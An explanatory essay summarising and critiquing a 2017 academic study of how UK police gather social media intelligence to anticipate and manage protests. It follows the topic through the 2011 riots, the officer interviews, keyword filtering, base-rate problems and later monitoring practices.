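# Social media intelligence and protest policing in the UK: the study by Lina Dencik, Arne Hintz and Zoe Carey

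## The study and the protest policing it examined

*Prediction, pre-emption and limits to dissent* is a study of how British police use social media data to prepare for and manage protests. Lina Dencik, Arne Hintz and Zoe Carey published it in the journal *New Media & Society*, online in 2017 and in print in 2018. They asked what police collect from sites such as Twitter and Facebook, how they use it, and how a post or person comes to count as a threat.

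Dencik, Hintz and Carey found that software sorted large numbers of posts but did not decide whom the police visited or arrested. Officers read the posts it picked out and weighed them against other intelligence. The sorting still affected what officers regarded as threatening, and the researchers argued that this limits people's room for dissent. They blamed the biases officers bring to the data, software designed for marketing, and a temptation to treat whatever is unpredictable as a risk. In their title, "prediction" means estimating from data what is likely to happen, and "pre-emption" means acting against a possible harm before it has taken shape.

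When the article came out, Dencik and Hintz were senior lecturers at Cardiff University's School of Journalism, Media and Cultural Studies and co-directors of the Data Justice Lab, and Carey was a doctoral student in sociology at The New School for Social Research in New York. The Media Democracy Fund, the Ford Foundation and the Open Society Foundations funded the research. The three authors and Hina Pandya had published the results at greater length in an October 2015 project report, *Managing ‘Threats’*, which also covers how police post on social media and an exercise in which the team collected tweets about real protests much as police might. The article concentrates on the interviews. The project built on an earlier Cardiff study of the aftermath of Edward Snowden's disclosures about mass surveillance, part of which dealt with how activists responded to being watched. That background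 may explain why the authors judge police monitoring mainly by its effect on dissent and say little about how much crime it prevents.

Police use the term open source intelligence (OSINT) for intelligence gathered from material that anyone can view without bypassing privacy settings. Social media intelligence (SOCMINT) is intelligence drawn from social media, in this study mostly from public posts. A public tweet counts as open source, but a message on a closed service such as BlackBerry Messenger does not. Whether a Facebook page counts depends on its owner's settings.

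### From animal rights units to the NDEDIU

In 2015 the police unit responsible for intelligence on protest was the National Domestic Extremism and Disorder Intelligence Unit (NDEDIU). Dencik and colleagues trace it to the militant animal rights campaigns of the late 1990s and 2000s, which mainly targeted animal testing laboratories. Regional Special Branches, the departments that handled political intelligence, had dealt with such campaigners until then. In 2001 the National Crime Squad gained a unit for "animal rights extremism", and in 2004 the remit of "domestic extremism" policing widened to include other protest movements.

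The widening began earlier than those dates suggest. The National Public Order Intelligence Unit (NPOIU) came under the domestic extremism heading in 2004, but it was founded in 1999, according to *Stronger controls needed for undercover deployments that tackle criminality* (2012) by Her Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary (HMIC), the official inspector of police forces. Draft terms of reference from 1999, which appear in Special Branch Files' *NPOIU formation*, named animal rights and environmental extremists as the main concern. The final version dropped those categories and covered crime and substantial threats to public order arising from "political extremism or protest activity". National police intelligence therefore already covered protest in general five years before 2004, and the change that year was largely one of label.

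The NPOIU later merged with the National Domestic Extremism Team and the National Extremism Tactical Coordination Unit to form the National Domestic Extremism Unit. This unit came under the Metropolitan Police's Counter Terrorism Command in 2011 and eventually became the NDEDIU.

By then the NPOIU had become notorious for its undercover work. The trial of six people over an alleged plan to close a Nottinghamshire power station had collapsed when the activities of one of its officers, Mark Kennedy, came to light. In its 2012 review, HMIC credited the unit's undercover officers with intelligence that let police prevent bombings and arson. It also found that the unit had seriously intruded into people's lives and had weaker controls than other units that used undercover officers against serious crime. *Preventing Political Violence in Britain* (2015), an academic history, describes a similar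 range in the undercover units' intelligence, from material that clearly prevented violence to information on fairly peaceful groups.

This scandal is part of the reason police turned to social media. The officer who had led the domestic extremism unit at the time told Dencik and colleagues that the criticism prompted a search for a "more proportional" way to gather information, one the public would find reasonable. Reading public posts seemed mild compared with sending an officer to live among activists for years. In their project report, Dencik and colleagues note that nobody told them whether police had scaled back the older undercover tactics.

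### The dispute over "domestic extremism"

The term "domestic extremism" never had a legally binding definition. Police usually explained it as "serious criminality". The word "domestic" distinguished it from Islamist terrorism, but that distinction blurred once counter-terrorism units took over the work. Dencik and colleagues cite a police presentation on terrorist threats that showed pictures of Occupy protesters, who campaigned against economic inequality, in the same context as al-Qaida and the IRA. Kevin Blowe of Netpol, a group that monitors the police, objected that such a label could cover almost any activists officers disliked. By 2015 ministers were also broadening "extremism" to include non-violent ideology.

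MI5's website once described domestic extremists as people who commit criminal acts in pursuit of a larger agenda and seek change outside the normal democratic process. According to The Justice Gap, an online magazine about law, Netpol complained that this ignored the place of direct action in democracy and the difference between civil disobedience and more serious crimes. MI5's wording could cover both an arsonist and a campaigner who blocks a road to change a law. In 2014 the Metropolitan Police adopted a narrower working definition. Powerbase's wiki page *Domestic Extremism* gives it as the activity of people who commit or plan serious crime from a political or ideological motive. The same page records that police had added people with no criminal record to the domestic extremism database.

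HMIC wanted the definition of "domestic extremism" to reflect the severity of the crimes involved. But its recommendation, as the Home Secretary, Theresa May, relayed it to Parliament in *National police units which provide intelligence on criminality associated with protest* (2012), also included "serious disruption to the life of the community" arising from crime. Even the tighter definition therefore covered some disruptive protest. The label matters to the social media study because it helped determine which groups police already knew about, and so whose posts they watched most closely before a march.

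### The riots of August 2011

On 4 August 2011 police shot dead Mark Duggan in Tottenham, north London. A protest outside the local police station two days later turned violent, and over the next four days rioting spread across London and to other English cities. The Home Secretary asked HMIC to identify lessons from the riots, and much of its report, *The rules of engagement* (2011), concerns what police saw or missed online.

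By the morning of Saturday 6 August, the day the rioting began, police already had public posts threatening officers. They had nothing from their community contacts to corroborate the posts, and they sent far too few officers to contain the disorder. Later they had more material than they could read. One Metropolitan Police officer remembered tweets dropping off the bottom of the screen before anyone had looked at them. Monitoring did sometimes work, as when officers reached Oxford Circus in time to confront 50 to 60 youths after a message had invited people to loot the shops. HMIC concluded that police had "much to learn about social media". It recommended an "all source" hub that would combine social media monitoring with other public order intelligence, and it listed commercial tools that could measure the mood of a crowd or identify key players in online discussions.

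The Universities' Police Science Institute at Cardiff, which HMIC consulted, thought it unclear whether anyone could have predicted the riots. One of the officers in the Dencik study suspected that monitoring would at least have picked up the rising tension. Nobody had tested this idea, so the case for investing in better monitoring was based on a plausible guess about a single, exceptional week.

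That week was also a poor model for an ordinary demonstration. In the ten worst-affected force areas, half of the roughly 5,100 recorded offences involved theft or similar crimes, and another 36 per cent were criminal damage. Police nevertheless came to use the capability they built in response routinely when preparing for marches. The Home Office funded a project to develop social media intelligence technology before the 2012 Olympics, as LCCSA's *In the Media*, a news digest for London criminal solicitors, reported at the time. The domestic extremism unit began using social media intelligence regularly that same year. Dencik and colleagues, citing a 2013 article in *Wired*, say the unit's social media team had 17 people.

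HMIC had wanted the new hub to be separate from the policing of domestic extremism, and in 2012 it repeated that public order and extremism were different police functions. Judging by the interviews, the two had not been separated by 2015. The "all source hub" that officers described was part of the NDEDIU, whose name included both extremism and disorder, and the unit was under counter-terrorism command.

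### Gillham's two models of protest policing

Dencik and colleagues treat these developments as part of a longer shift from negotiated management to strategic incapacitation, which the sociologist Patrick Gillham described in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Under negotiated management, organisers apply for permits and plan the event with police, who accept some disruption. Under strategic incapacitation, police try to isolate or neutralise the people who might disrupt an event. They gather and share information about risks, use pre-emptive arrests and less-lethal weapons against selected protesters, and control the space in which a crowd can move.

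Police need information about organisers under either model, whether to know whom to negotiate with or whom to stop. Officers in the study still described visiting organisers beforehand to ask how they could help a protest go safely. This would suit the older approach, although organisers may not see an unexpected police visit as help.

The authors' British examples of the newer model are checkpoints and searches that discourage people from attending, pre-emptive arrests, and "kettling", in which police hold a crowd inside a cordon. They take these examples from a 2013 article by the researcher Val Swain. The examples show that British police used such tactics, but the study does not measure how often police used them before and after any given date. The authors brought the shift from one model to the other to their interviews as a frame, and five interviews in a single summer could not have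 established it.

Crime forecasting also contributed to the change. Several British forces, including Kent and Greater Manchester, had tried PredPol, an American program that uses records of past crimes to predict where crimes such as burglary are likely. Burglary suits this method because it is frequent and tends to recur in the same streets. There are far fewer comparable protests, so police relied more on their existing knowledge of a group and on what people wrote beforehand.

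### The interviews

The researchers spoke to five senior officers, each in person and for about 90 minutes on average, in August and September 2015. The article identifies them by role and letter:

- A: head of open source and social media at the National Counter Terrorism Police Functions Command
- B: head of digital engagement at the College of Policing, the professional body for police
- C: former head of the NDEDIU and chief officer lead for the National Police Coordination Centre (NPoCC), which coordinates forces on protest and disorder
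- D: head of a team of communications data investigators
- E: a regional officer in Prevent, the government's counter-radicalisation programme, who led a social media taskforce

Dencik and colleagues originally planned to interview only members of the NDEDIU. They explain in the project report that the unit's structure and secrecy made this impractical, so they widened the search to other senior officers who worked with social media. They asked why the police collected the data, what kinds of analysis and software they used, how this affected tactics, and how the police themselves used social media to talk to the public.

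Officer A did not allow a recording. In the recorded interviews, officers made some remarks about tactics and capabilities off the record, and the researchers left these out. Police also withheld the names of the specialised software they had bought. The article quotes mainly from the recorded interviews and from officers on the intelligence side. All of its longer quotations come from Officers C and D, so much of its detail about the monitoring of protests depends on these two people.

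This sample is good evidence of how senior officers understood and justified the practice. They had set up units or helped to write guidance, and could explain why police wanted the data and which categories they sorted it into. Some of their statements are more credible because they are unflattering, such as D's admission that the police who used the algorithms did not understand how they worked. Their reassurances need more caution. A police service under criticism has good reason to stress that a trained officer checks what the software flags, and the researchers had no case files or observations to test that claim against.

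Five interviews also cannot show how often monitoring led to a visit or an arrest, or what police chose to conceal. England and Wales have 43 police forces, and B described 43 "different flavours" of using social media to talk to the public; their intelligence work may have varied just as much. Dencik and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and suggest checking what officers told them against court evidence and direct observation. In September 2015 they held a one-day workshop with police, Netpol, Privacy International and other campaign groups, but its rules barred them from quoting anyone. They interviewed no protesters, so they inferred their conclusion about dissent from police practice, without testimony from people who stayed at home or chose their words carefully because the police might be reading.

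## How police turn public posts into intelligence about a protest

In 2015 police usually began monitoring a protest because they had already heard about it from other intelligence or the news, officers told Dencik and colleagues. Tension in an area or an incident that might provoke a particular group could also prompt a search. The officers said they did not monitor communities in general, although police were considering searches for hostile mentions of the police themselves, which Officer D called "looking for reputational risks for the force".

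Police started collecting posts about a week before an event and continued during it. Because they searched by event, they gathered posts from anyone who mentioned it, including journalists and people who did not intend to go. However, police guidance required authorisation for repeatedly checking one person's profile.

The NDEDIU bought its software from several companies, some of it off the shelf and some through a procurement process. It could suggest changes but had no part in the design. Police also used ordinary tools such as TweetDeck and Hootsuite, which let anyone follow several streams of posts on one screen. Most of the programs came from marketing, where companies use them to find out what people think of a product. The developers or private training firms taught officers how to use them.

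Officers searched by writing queries. D described looking for posts that contained one term in association with a second and also a third, then checking the results and adding words to include or exclude. Police tried out new programs on real events, and Dencik and colleagues gathered that police used several for each event to allow for the biases of any one. This helps only if the programs make different mistakes, and programs that search the same tweets for the same words will miss the same things.

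One officer played down the whole toolkit, saying "all our tools can do nothing more than Google." The software made it possible to go through the posts about a large event, which nobody could have done by hand, although anyone may have been able to find each post with a search engine.

### The five types of analysis

Keyword searching was the most common form of analysis. Officers drew up a list of threat words, such as "flare", "gun" or "knife", and the software picked out the posts that contained them. The list changed with the type of event, the location and the people likely to attend, and some words could count for more than others. Officers also had to allow for double meanings. D's example was "flared trousers as opposed to a flare being set off". Excluding the word "trousers" deals with that case, but jokes and posts warning people not to bring flares are harder to exclude because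 they use the same words as a threat.

Police also used posts to estimate how many people would come, who they would be and how militant they were. Officer C said that many organisers set up public Facebook pages for their events, which give "a good feeling" for numbers. These pages are a rough guide at best, since people who click to say they are going may not turn up. C also thought it reasonable to look at whether people's words and symbols suggested violence. To assess risk, police relied heavily on what they already knew, and paid particular attention to the accounts of groups they associated with disorder at earlier protests.

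A third use was to find influencers, people with a wide reach online, whether or not they help to organise the protest. Police became interested in them after the 2011 riots, when DJs turned out to be influential. Tools such as Klout, which scored people's online influence, could identify them from their followers and retweets. Police might then talk to them before the event or check whether they were encouraging crime. C worried about people whose calls for violence are repeated by thousands of others, while D thought police should take an interest only if someone was influencing a crowd to break the law. The officers did not always distinguish influencers from organisers. The difference hardly matters in marketing, where the category comes from, but it matters to police who want to discuss a route or the number of stewards.

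Sentiment analysis, in which software classes posts as positive or negative, played little part. One officer called it "over-rated", and police did not think it good enough to guide decisions during an event. C saw some value in knowing whether a crowd was angry with the police, who might then change their tactics. These judgements were about the software of 2015, which had trouble with differences in language between places, age groups and cultures.

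Location data played only a small part because, according to Officer A, less than 2 per cent of tweets carried a geographical tag. Police therefore searched for place names to find out where people might gather.

### From flagged posts to an intelligence report

The software put the posts that matched a query into a PDF document, which an officer read. D said that one of the posts might be of real interest, and the officer would put that one into an intelligence report. Police called this human assessment "professional judgement". C said that algorithms "only shape our thoughts rather than make the decision". That is a fair description of how police handled the posts in the document, but the software decided which posts to leave out, and officers never saw those.

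Police then compared the selected material with other intelligence in the "all source hub", including reports from informants and undercover officers, existing databases, and what had happened the last time a group protested. This comparison can expose an empty boast online, but it can also lead police to dismiss a real warning, as it did on the first day of the 2011 riots. The check is also weaker if a database entry is based on little more than attendance at an earlier protest.

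The study gives figures for the whole process only for the 2012 London Olympics. Police collected 31 million tweets that contained keywords related to the Games. Automated filtering cut these to 15,000, or about one in 2,000. Officers produced 2,500 intelligence reports from the remaining tweets, one for every six.

These ratios show how much reading the software saved, not how accurate it was. The unit's social media team of 17 could get through 15,000 tweets by reading fewer than 900 each. Dencik and colleagues don't report how many of the 2,500 reports described a real threat, or how many real threats were among the nearly 31 million tweets the software discarded, and both figures are needed to judge accuracy. One report for every six tweets could mean that the filter was good at finding relevant material, or that officers wrote up a lot of trivia. The Olympics were also an exceptional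 security operation, so the ratios may be a poor guide to an ordinary march.

### What police did with the intelligence

An intelligence report could lead to a visit, an arrest or a different plan for the day. D gave the example of someone who announced online that he would set off flares at a protest. If possessing the flares was illegal, police might go to his house and arrest him before he left. If he had only promised to "cause mayhem", they might visit him, tell him they knew of his plans and suggest "another course of action". If he came anyway, they would look for other ways to disrupt him.

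D presented all this as what police might do, and neither the article nor the project report describes a case in which a post led to an arrest before a protest. The interviews support only the claim that officers saw arrest as an available response to a post. D was more definite about the visits to organisers, which police had already made.

Police also used the intelligence to decide how many officers to send and how forceful to be, and they could change tactics during the event as new posts came in. They seldom replied to worrying posts online. Dencik and colleagues collected 57,870 tweets from 143 British police accounts in the first week of September 2015 and found that they were mostly about things like theft, assaults and traffic accidents. None of the hashtags seemed to refer to domestic extremism or disorder. A protester who followed the local force on Twitter would have seen little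 sign that police were reading posts about the protest.

### The researchers' own monitoring exercise

Dencik and colleagues also tried the method on three London protests in 2015. They used COSMOS, a program Cardiff University had developed to analyse social media in connection with public safety, to run the same types of analysis that officers had described.

| Protest | Search terms | Collection dates | Tweets |
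|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-austerity march, 20 June | #junedemo, #endausteritynow, #anti-austerity | 16–23 June | 322,005 |
| Refugee solidarity march, 12 September | #solidaritywithrefugees, #refugeeswelcomeUK | 9–11 September | 245 |
| Protests against the DSEI arms fair, September | Six hashtags, including #stopdsei | 9–11 September | 6,800 |

For the anti-austerity march, the researchers analysed a systematic sample of 53,688 tweets, or one in six. Only 70 of these (about 0.1 per cent) had location data, far below even the 2 per cent Officer A had mentioned. Place names did not help much either. The most common were London and Glasgow, along with vague words such as "square" and "streets". "Church" also appeared often, and the researchers could not tell whether it meant a place or an institution. It may well have meant neither, since the singer Charlotte Church supported the march and was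 a popular subject of the tweets.

About 75 per cent of the tweets about the march dated from the day itself, 20 per cent from the three days after it and only 5 per cent from before. The researchers reasonably concluded that Twitter would not have been a rich source for predicting what would happen. Even so, 5 per cent of the 322,005 tweets is about 16,000, slightly more than officers had left to read after filtering for the entire Olympics. The low percentage shows that people used these hashtags mainly to share news of the march, but the earlier tweets may still have contained useful information. The researchers also started collecting tweets only four days before the march.

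The search for influential accounts only sometimes identified organisers. At the anti-austerity march it identified the People's Assembly, which ran the event, but not the individuals who had organised it. Many of the other popular accounts belonged to journalists, celebrities, politicians and internet personalities. One account that users mentioned especially often had about 35,800 followers and tweeted about all sorts of news. Its followers seldom engaged with other accounts in the discussion, and the researchers did not think its owner had helped to organise anything. The network around the refugee march had no obvious centre. At the arms fair, the two most retweeted accounts belonged to Stop the Arms Fair and Campaign Against Arms Trade, which were probably both organisers. The method therefore worked best at identifying groups that police had little need to search for, since they campaigned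 publicly under their own names.

Threat words raised a different problem at a protest against an arms fair, because "arms", "weapons", "guns" and "bomb" describe what people are protesting about and so don't distinguish threats from ordinary posts. It would be sensible to take them off the list, but the software would then be less likely to pick up a post from someone who meant to bring a weapon. "Blockade" was more informative because it might have referred to an actual plan, though one to obstruct the fair and not necessarily to hurt anyone.

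In the anti-austerity sample, "violence" appeared 69 times and "violent" in 19 tweets. The hashtag #blackbloc, which refers to a tactic in which protesters dress in black and cover their faces, sometimes to damage property without being recognised, appeared 44 times. Other groups on the march had borrowed the word "bloc", and #greenbloc was much more common, with 202 mentions, while #justicebloc had 67 and #housingbloc 43. The researchers also searched for fracking and animal rights, because they assumed that the history of "domestic extremism" policing might lead officers to do the same. Fracking came up in 86 tweets, which suggests a threat only if the person who writes the keyword list has already decided that opponents of fracking are one.

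The researchers' sentiment analysis was inconclusive. They tested 12 key terms from the march and typically found a wide spread of positive and negative tweets for each, which supports the officers' low opinion of the technique at the time.

The exercise has serious limits as an imitation of police work. It covered only Twitter, while officers also used Facebook to estimate attendance. The researchers did not have the police's software, and relying on outsiders for data compromised their sample. Their dataset did not show which words occurred together, so they could not tell whether "kicking" was part of "kicking off". The queries D described could combine words, and an officer would have read the tweets. Police could also have compared the results with their databases.

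The two September collections lasted three days and stopped before the main day of protest. The figure of 245 tweets for the refugee march probably reflects the choice of search terms. The researchers had not searched for the more general hashtag #refugeeswelcome in connection with the march, though it appeared in many of the tweets about the arms fair. They also did not compare any of their possible warning signs with what later happened on the streets. The exercise therefore shows how ambiguous the tweets are and how much depends on who chooses the search terms, but not how often police drew the wrong conclusion from such material.

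### Monitoring in 2025 and 2026

Alice Hancock, an internet intelligence researcher at Thames Valley Police, describes a week in her job in *Diary of an internet intelligence investigation researcher* (2025), written for a magazine of the College of Policing. On Monday she scans police systems and online sources for protests that might affect the force's resources. She looks for large crowds in built-up areas, groups that have blocked roads before and contentious causes. One protest on a busy high street meets these criteria, and her assessment goes to a planning meeting with the operations and neighbourhood teams.

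The next day her supervisor tells her about a possible non-violent protest against an organisation that evening. Hancock searches social media and the group's history, and finds that its protests have always been short and peaceful. This reduces the need for public order officers, but she keeps watching for changes. Later in the week she sets up online alerts for an international summit on AI safety in Milton Keynes. When officers there stop a man who is filming a secured area, she examines his "online footprint" and concludes that he is a local resident worried about road closures.

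Much of this matches what officers described in 2015, including relying on a group's record and monitoring events live. Hancock's work appears to differ in that she finds protests by searching for them, whereas the officers in the study usually heard about an event first and then began to monitor it. She also works in a small team within a local force, and several of her criteria concern disruption and staffing more than crime. Her example of the peaceful group is evidence that monitoring does not always lead to heavier policing. However, this is one employee's account of a week that went well, published in a magazine for police. Part of it is also older than its publication date suggests, since the British government hosted that summit in November 2023.

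Hancock does not mention any AI tools. Other police statements suggest such tools may be in use, but they are vague. In *Policing Took Action* (2025), the National Police Chiefs' Council said police had used "social listening platforms" during the riots that followed the murder of three girls in Southport in July 2024. Social listening is a marketing term for tracking what people say online about a brand or topic. The council added that police were developing technology to assess "real-time public sentiment" to help them monitor community tensions. Officers had dismissed this kind of analysis as over-rated in 2015, but police now wanted to invest in it. The council did not name a product, explain how it worked or give any results.

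Current language models can easily tell from context whether a post is about flared trousers or a flare, and whether it calls for violence or complains about it. The officers' low opinion of sentiment analysis is therefore no guide to what police could do now. But better language analysis would still not settle whether someone who writes an angry post intends to act on it, which was the harder part of the officers' task.

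It is not documented whether police use language models to sort or interpret posts about protests. The police themselves may not know all the software they use. In May 2025 the inspectorate, by then called HMICFRS, recommended that they identify "the full range of technical solutions" they used, or could use, to monitor and analyse online information about disorder. The recommendation appears in the Staffordshire Police, Fire and Crime Commissioner's *PCC and CC Force Inspection response record*. The Independent reported that ministers have since funded a national team for internet intelligence, but this does not show which tools its staff use.

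The best available survey, a 2026 academic mapping by the Probable Futures project, found 70 uses of AI in criminal justice in England and Wales. According to Statewatch's *England and Wales*, at least 27 of these tools were in use and another 27 had been trialled. About 40 per cent of the tools used generative AI for at least one task, such as summarising documents. Statewatch's examples include predicting burglaries and reoffending and analysing video, but not sorting posts about protests. The government's stated priority for police AI is to free officers from paperwork, according to *Police.AI*, a commentary from the defence and security think tank RUSI.

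Police may still use such tools on protest posts. Statewatch thinks it very likely that the mapping missed some systems. The government plans a national register of police AI, but forces will apparently not have to complete it, and it may omit tools on grounds of national security, law enforcement or commercial interest. Software for monitoring protests could plausibly fall under all three.

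## How data analysis changes who counts as a threat

### Prediction, prevention and pre-emption

Suppose two rival groups plan to march through the same town on a Saturday, and their supporters fought the last time they met. Police make a prediction when they read posts about both marches and estimate a one in five chance of another fight. Persuading the organisers to take separate routes is prevention, because it removes a known cause of the fight. Pre-emption would be visiting a man who has posted angrily about the other group and advising him to stay at home because he might fight, even though he has never fought anyone and has no plans to.

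Dencik and colleagues take their idea of pre-emption from the philosopher Brian Massumi, who wrote about American security policy after 11 September 2001. Massumi (2017) distinguishes it from both prevention and deterrence. At a march, for example, deterrence would mean lining the route with officers so that anyone tempted to fight expects to be arrested. He thinks pre-emption defines the present period the way deterrence defined the Cold War. A review of his book *Ontopower* in Strategic Studies Quarterly, a US Air Force journal, describes the change as one "from fact to potential".

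In Massumi's view, better intelligence cannot remove the uncertainty, because the threat "has not yet even emerged" and there is nothing definite to find out. The researchers argue that data analysis seems to let police perceive such a threat, since it turns past behaviour into patterns that look like scientific evidence about the future. In a 2016 post for the LSE's Media Policy Project blog, Dencik connected this with what Massumi calls "affective facts". If people feel threatened, the feeling can justify action whether or not there was any danger, because the harm could always have come later.

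This theory fits only some of what the officers described. In Officer D's example, a man announces that he will set off illegal flares. Arresting him would be fairly ordinary policing prompted by a post. The man who promises "mayhem" fits the theory better because his threat is so vague. The routine search through everyone's posts about an event, before police know whether there is anything to find, fits best. Dencik, Hintz and Carey discuss all of these as pre-emption, along with friendly visits to organisers, which makes police practice look more uniform than it was.

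### How software and officers define a threat together

The central claim of the 2017 article is that threats emerge from a "continuous human–computer negotiation". "Negotiation" is a metaphor, but in practice officers do adapt their questions to what the software can count. An officer who wants to know who might lead a crowd gets a list of the accounts with the most followers or retweets. The officer may dismiss most of them, but the list still determines whom the officer considers, and it will omit someone with 12 followers who is planning an attack.

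On this view, officers write the queries and judge the results, so the algorithm does not decide who is a threat. The results also depend on those queries, the program's categories and what police already believe, so the data is not neutral. The interviews support both points well.

Dencik, Hintz and Carey give less support to the further claim that data analysis "transforms" what police regard as a threat. To show that, they would need to compare the groups that worried police before and after 2012, or have officers assess the same event with and without the software. Officer C's remarks suggest that much stayed the same, since police already knew many of the groups they watched. The claim is better read as describing how police ideas of a threat could change. The researchers give three reasons to think such a change would limit dissent.

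### Old biases in new data

An officer who reads a flagged post can see that it is a joke and correct the software's mistake, but the officer also brings beliefs about who causes trouble. C said of some groups that "they don't protest peacefully and they never have". If police search hardest for posts by those groups, they will find more worrying ones, write more reports and have more reason to watch the groups next time. They will write no reports about a group they ignore, however its members behave.

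Dencik, Hintz and Carey fear that data analysis could lead police to treat people as threats merely because they attended earlier protests. They cite a newspaper report about an 85-year-old peace campaigner whom police had classified as a domestic extremist. They add that trust in data can hide this bias, because a search result looks more objective than an officer's opinion of a group.

The study's main weakness here is that its interviews show police using discretion but don't show biased outcomes. It would be evidence of bias if police treated two groups with similar records of conduct differently, but the study makes no such comparison. Its sources on discrimination are about data mining and predictive policing in general. A group's past can also be good evidence of the threat it poses. Police would be negligent to ignore a group that had started fights at its last five marches, and a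 peaceful record can lead them to send fewer officers, as in the Thames Valley researcher's diary.

The researchers could reply that a record is a reason for concern if it contains convictions for violence, but not if it only shows attendance at a march. That seems right, and since police had put people without criminal records on the domestic extremism database, the worry about old biases is reasonable even without proof of unfair treatment. There is less support for the idea that faith in data conceals the bias. The officers in the study showed little faith in their software, and several of their remarks were about its mistakes. Someone who saw only the finished intelligence report might trust it more, but the researchers have no evidence about that.

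### Marketing categories and criticism of the police

Developers designed measures of "sentiment" and "influence" for companies that monitor their brands. These companies want to know about every complaint, especially one from a person with many followers, because complaints can cost them sales. Dencik and colleagues argue that when police adopt these measures, they may start to treat popularity or negative language as signs of a threat, although neither is an offence. Their clearest example is the proposal to monitor "reputational risks for the force". Someone who posts that officers behaved brutally at a march may damage the image of the police without endangering the public.

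The researchers also object that neither police nor the public can see how the programs work, which is a fair criticism whatever industry a program came from. An officer who acts on a program's ranking of accounts may be unable to explain why one account ranks above another.

The argument about marketing is weaker, because people can use a tool for purposes its designers didn't intend. One officer called sentiment analysis over-rated, and D asked whether being an influencer made someone "a bad person". The reputational monitoring was only a proposal, and police can have good reasons to read criticism of themselves. For example, they might back off if they learned that a crowd was angry with them.

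Despite this caution, a busy unit may come to rely on counts of followers and negative words because software makes them easy to produce. Whether it does will depend on the judgement of its head, and the next head may be less careful than D.

In a later case, a body linked to the Home Office, rather than a police force, recorded criticism of the Prevent programme. The campaign group Rights and Security International released documents about this body, the Prevent Standards and Compliance Unit, in September 2026. According to *Government monitoring X for people who publicly criticise Prevent* (Smith, 2026), the unit logged 77 "observations" about critics of Prevent between March 2024 and February 2025. Most came from X, formerly Twitter, and many were posts by individuals. Others were from or about organisations such as Hope Not Hate and the Open Rights Group, and the unit also logged articles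 from *The Guardian* and *The Telegraph*.

The unit stored this material as "open-source complaints" and tried to verify the claims. The Home Office refused to release the information until the group won an appeal to the Information Commissioner's Office. Smith, who works for the group, objected that people should be able to criticise government policy "without getting put on a list".

A more innocent explanation is that a body responsible for standards has reason to collect complaints, including public ones. But it could do so without keeping the complainants' names, and the group does not know what else the unit did with the material or whether it shared it. The documents show that officials had gathered and stored criticism of a security programme, but not that the unit regarded the critics as threats.

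They also do not show that marketing software was responsible. It is unclear whether the unit used any automated tools, and one person with a search box could easily find 77 entries in a year, or about three a fortnight. If the unit worked that way, the case suggests that an institution's wish to know what its critics are saying matters more than the software it owns.

### When uncertainty counts as risk

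The researchers' third concern is that social media data are nearly always inconclusive. People exaggerate online, and someone unfamiliar with a platform's conventions may misread what its users post. Friends on a website may hardly know each other. Police who feel they must prevent disorder might treat this uncertainty as a risk in itself and come to see possible threats as probable.

Dencik and colleagues ask in their discussion whether police will interpret the "possible" in this way. In their conclusion, they state that inconclusive activity "comes to be interpreted as a risk", as Dencik had already done in the 2016 post. The interviews do not justify the stronger wording. The researchers did not count how often police intervened on weak evidence, and D said an arrest depended on there being something criminal in the person's post.

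There is still some reason to expect police to intervene when in doubt. HMIC criticised them for sending too few officers on the first day of the 2011 riots. An unnecessary visit to a protester was unlikely to lead to an inquiry, so the officer who made the decision would usually face less trouble for a false alarm than for a missed threat.

The article's explanation of the statistics is confusing. It contrasts predictability with probability, which it says "relies on knowing all information". But people normally use probabilities because they do not have all the information. A weather forecaster can give a 30 per cent chance of rain without knowing the position of every cloud, and the forecast is good if it rains on about 30 per cent of such days. To estimate the probability that a threatening post is serious, police would need to know how often comparable posts had led to harm. The researchers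 may mean that this estimate is only as good as the data behind it, which is true. They add in their conclusion that the information would have to be "correct, representative and unbiased", which states the requirement more usefully.

The problem is easier to see with numbers. In this invented example, people write 100,000 posts about a march, and 10 of them are real threats. The software catches 90 per cent of the real threats and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other posts:

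- Real threats flagged: 90 per cent of 10, or 9
- False alarms: 1 per cent of 99,990, or about 1,000
- Share of flagged posts that are real threats: 9 out of about 1,009, or 0.9 per cent

The software classifies 99 per cent of all posts correctly, yet more than 99 per cent of its alarms are false because real threats are so rare, which statisticians call a low base rate. Better software would help, but even if it wrongly flagged only 0.1 per cent of harmless posts, it would still raise about 100 false alarms for the 9 real threats.

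Professional judgement helps too. Suppose an officer reads all 1,009 posts from the original example, keeps every real threat and dismisses 95 per cent of the false alarms. That leaves about 59 posts, 50 of them harmless. If police visited all 59 authors, about five visits in six would be to people who posed no threat.

This supports the researchers' concern even if officers are not prejudiced and do not panic, since they only have to forget how rare real threats are. But the harm depends on what police do with the posts. It may be reasonable for them to read a thousand posts to find nine threats, but unreasonable to visit a thousand homes.

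### Detecting disorder from tweets

Public posts can still reveal disorder early. Alsaedi, Burnap and Rana (2017), in *Can we predict a riot?*, tested a detection system on 1.6 million tweets from the riots of August 2011. The system first used a classifier trained on 5,000 hand-labelled tweets to separate tweets about events from the rest. It then grouped similar tweets, so that posts about the same fire would form one cluster, and chose a tweet to summarise each cluster. The training tweets came from a collection about the Middle East in 2015, so the system had not simply learned the vocabulary of the English riots.

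The researchers compared the results with the Metropolitan Police's published record of incidents:

| Incident | In the police record | Found by the system | Share of record found | Share of detections that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 311 | 214 | 69% | 75% |
| Protest | 187 | 143 | 76% | 78% |
| Stabbing | 5 | 4 | 80% | 64% |
| Shooting | 4 | 3 | 75% | 57% |

About three-quarters of the detections of fires and protests were correct, compared with fewer than one in a hundred in the invented example. One reason is that the riots had a much higher base rate, with hundreds of real incidents in a few days, and many people might tweet about the same one. During a peaceful march there would be few or no incidents to find, but people would still make jokes and spread rumours. The riot data also came from a search for hashtags such as #londonriots and #riotcleanup, which people had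 little reason to use before the rioting. The test therefore gives little indication of how many false alarms the system would raise at an ordinary protest.

In Enfield, north London, tweets came before the police record for 14 of the 16 incidents that appeared in both. The average lead was 23 minutes, and the longest was 72 minutes, for the first break-ins at shops. (The university's press release, *Detecting riots with Twitter* (2017), gives 83 minutes.) These figures probably overstate the lead a little, because they seem to use the time each tweet was posted, and a working system would have needed time to collect and group the tweets. Gizmodo reported that a tweet about a smashed phone shop went out at 9.54pm, exactly when the system is supposed to have detected the incident.

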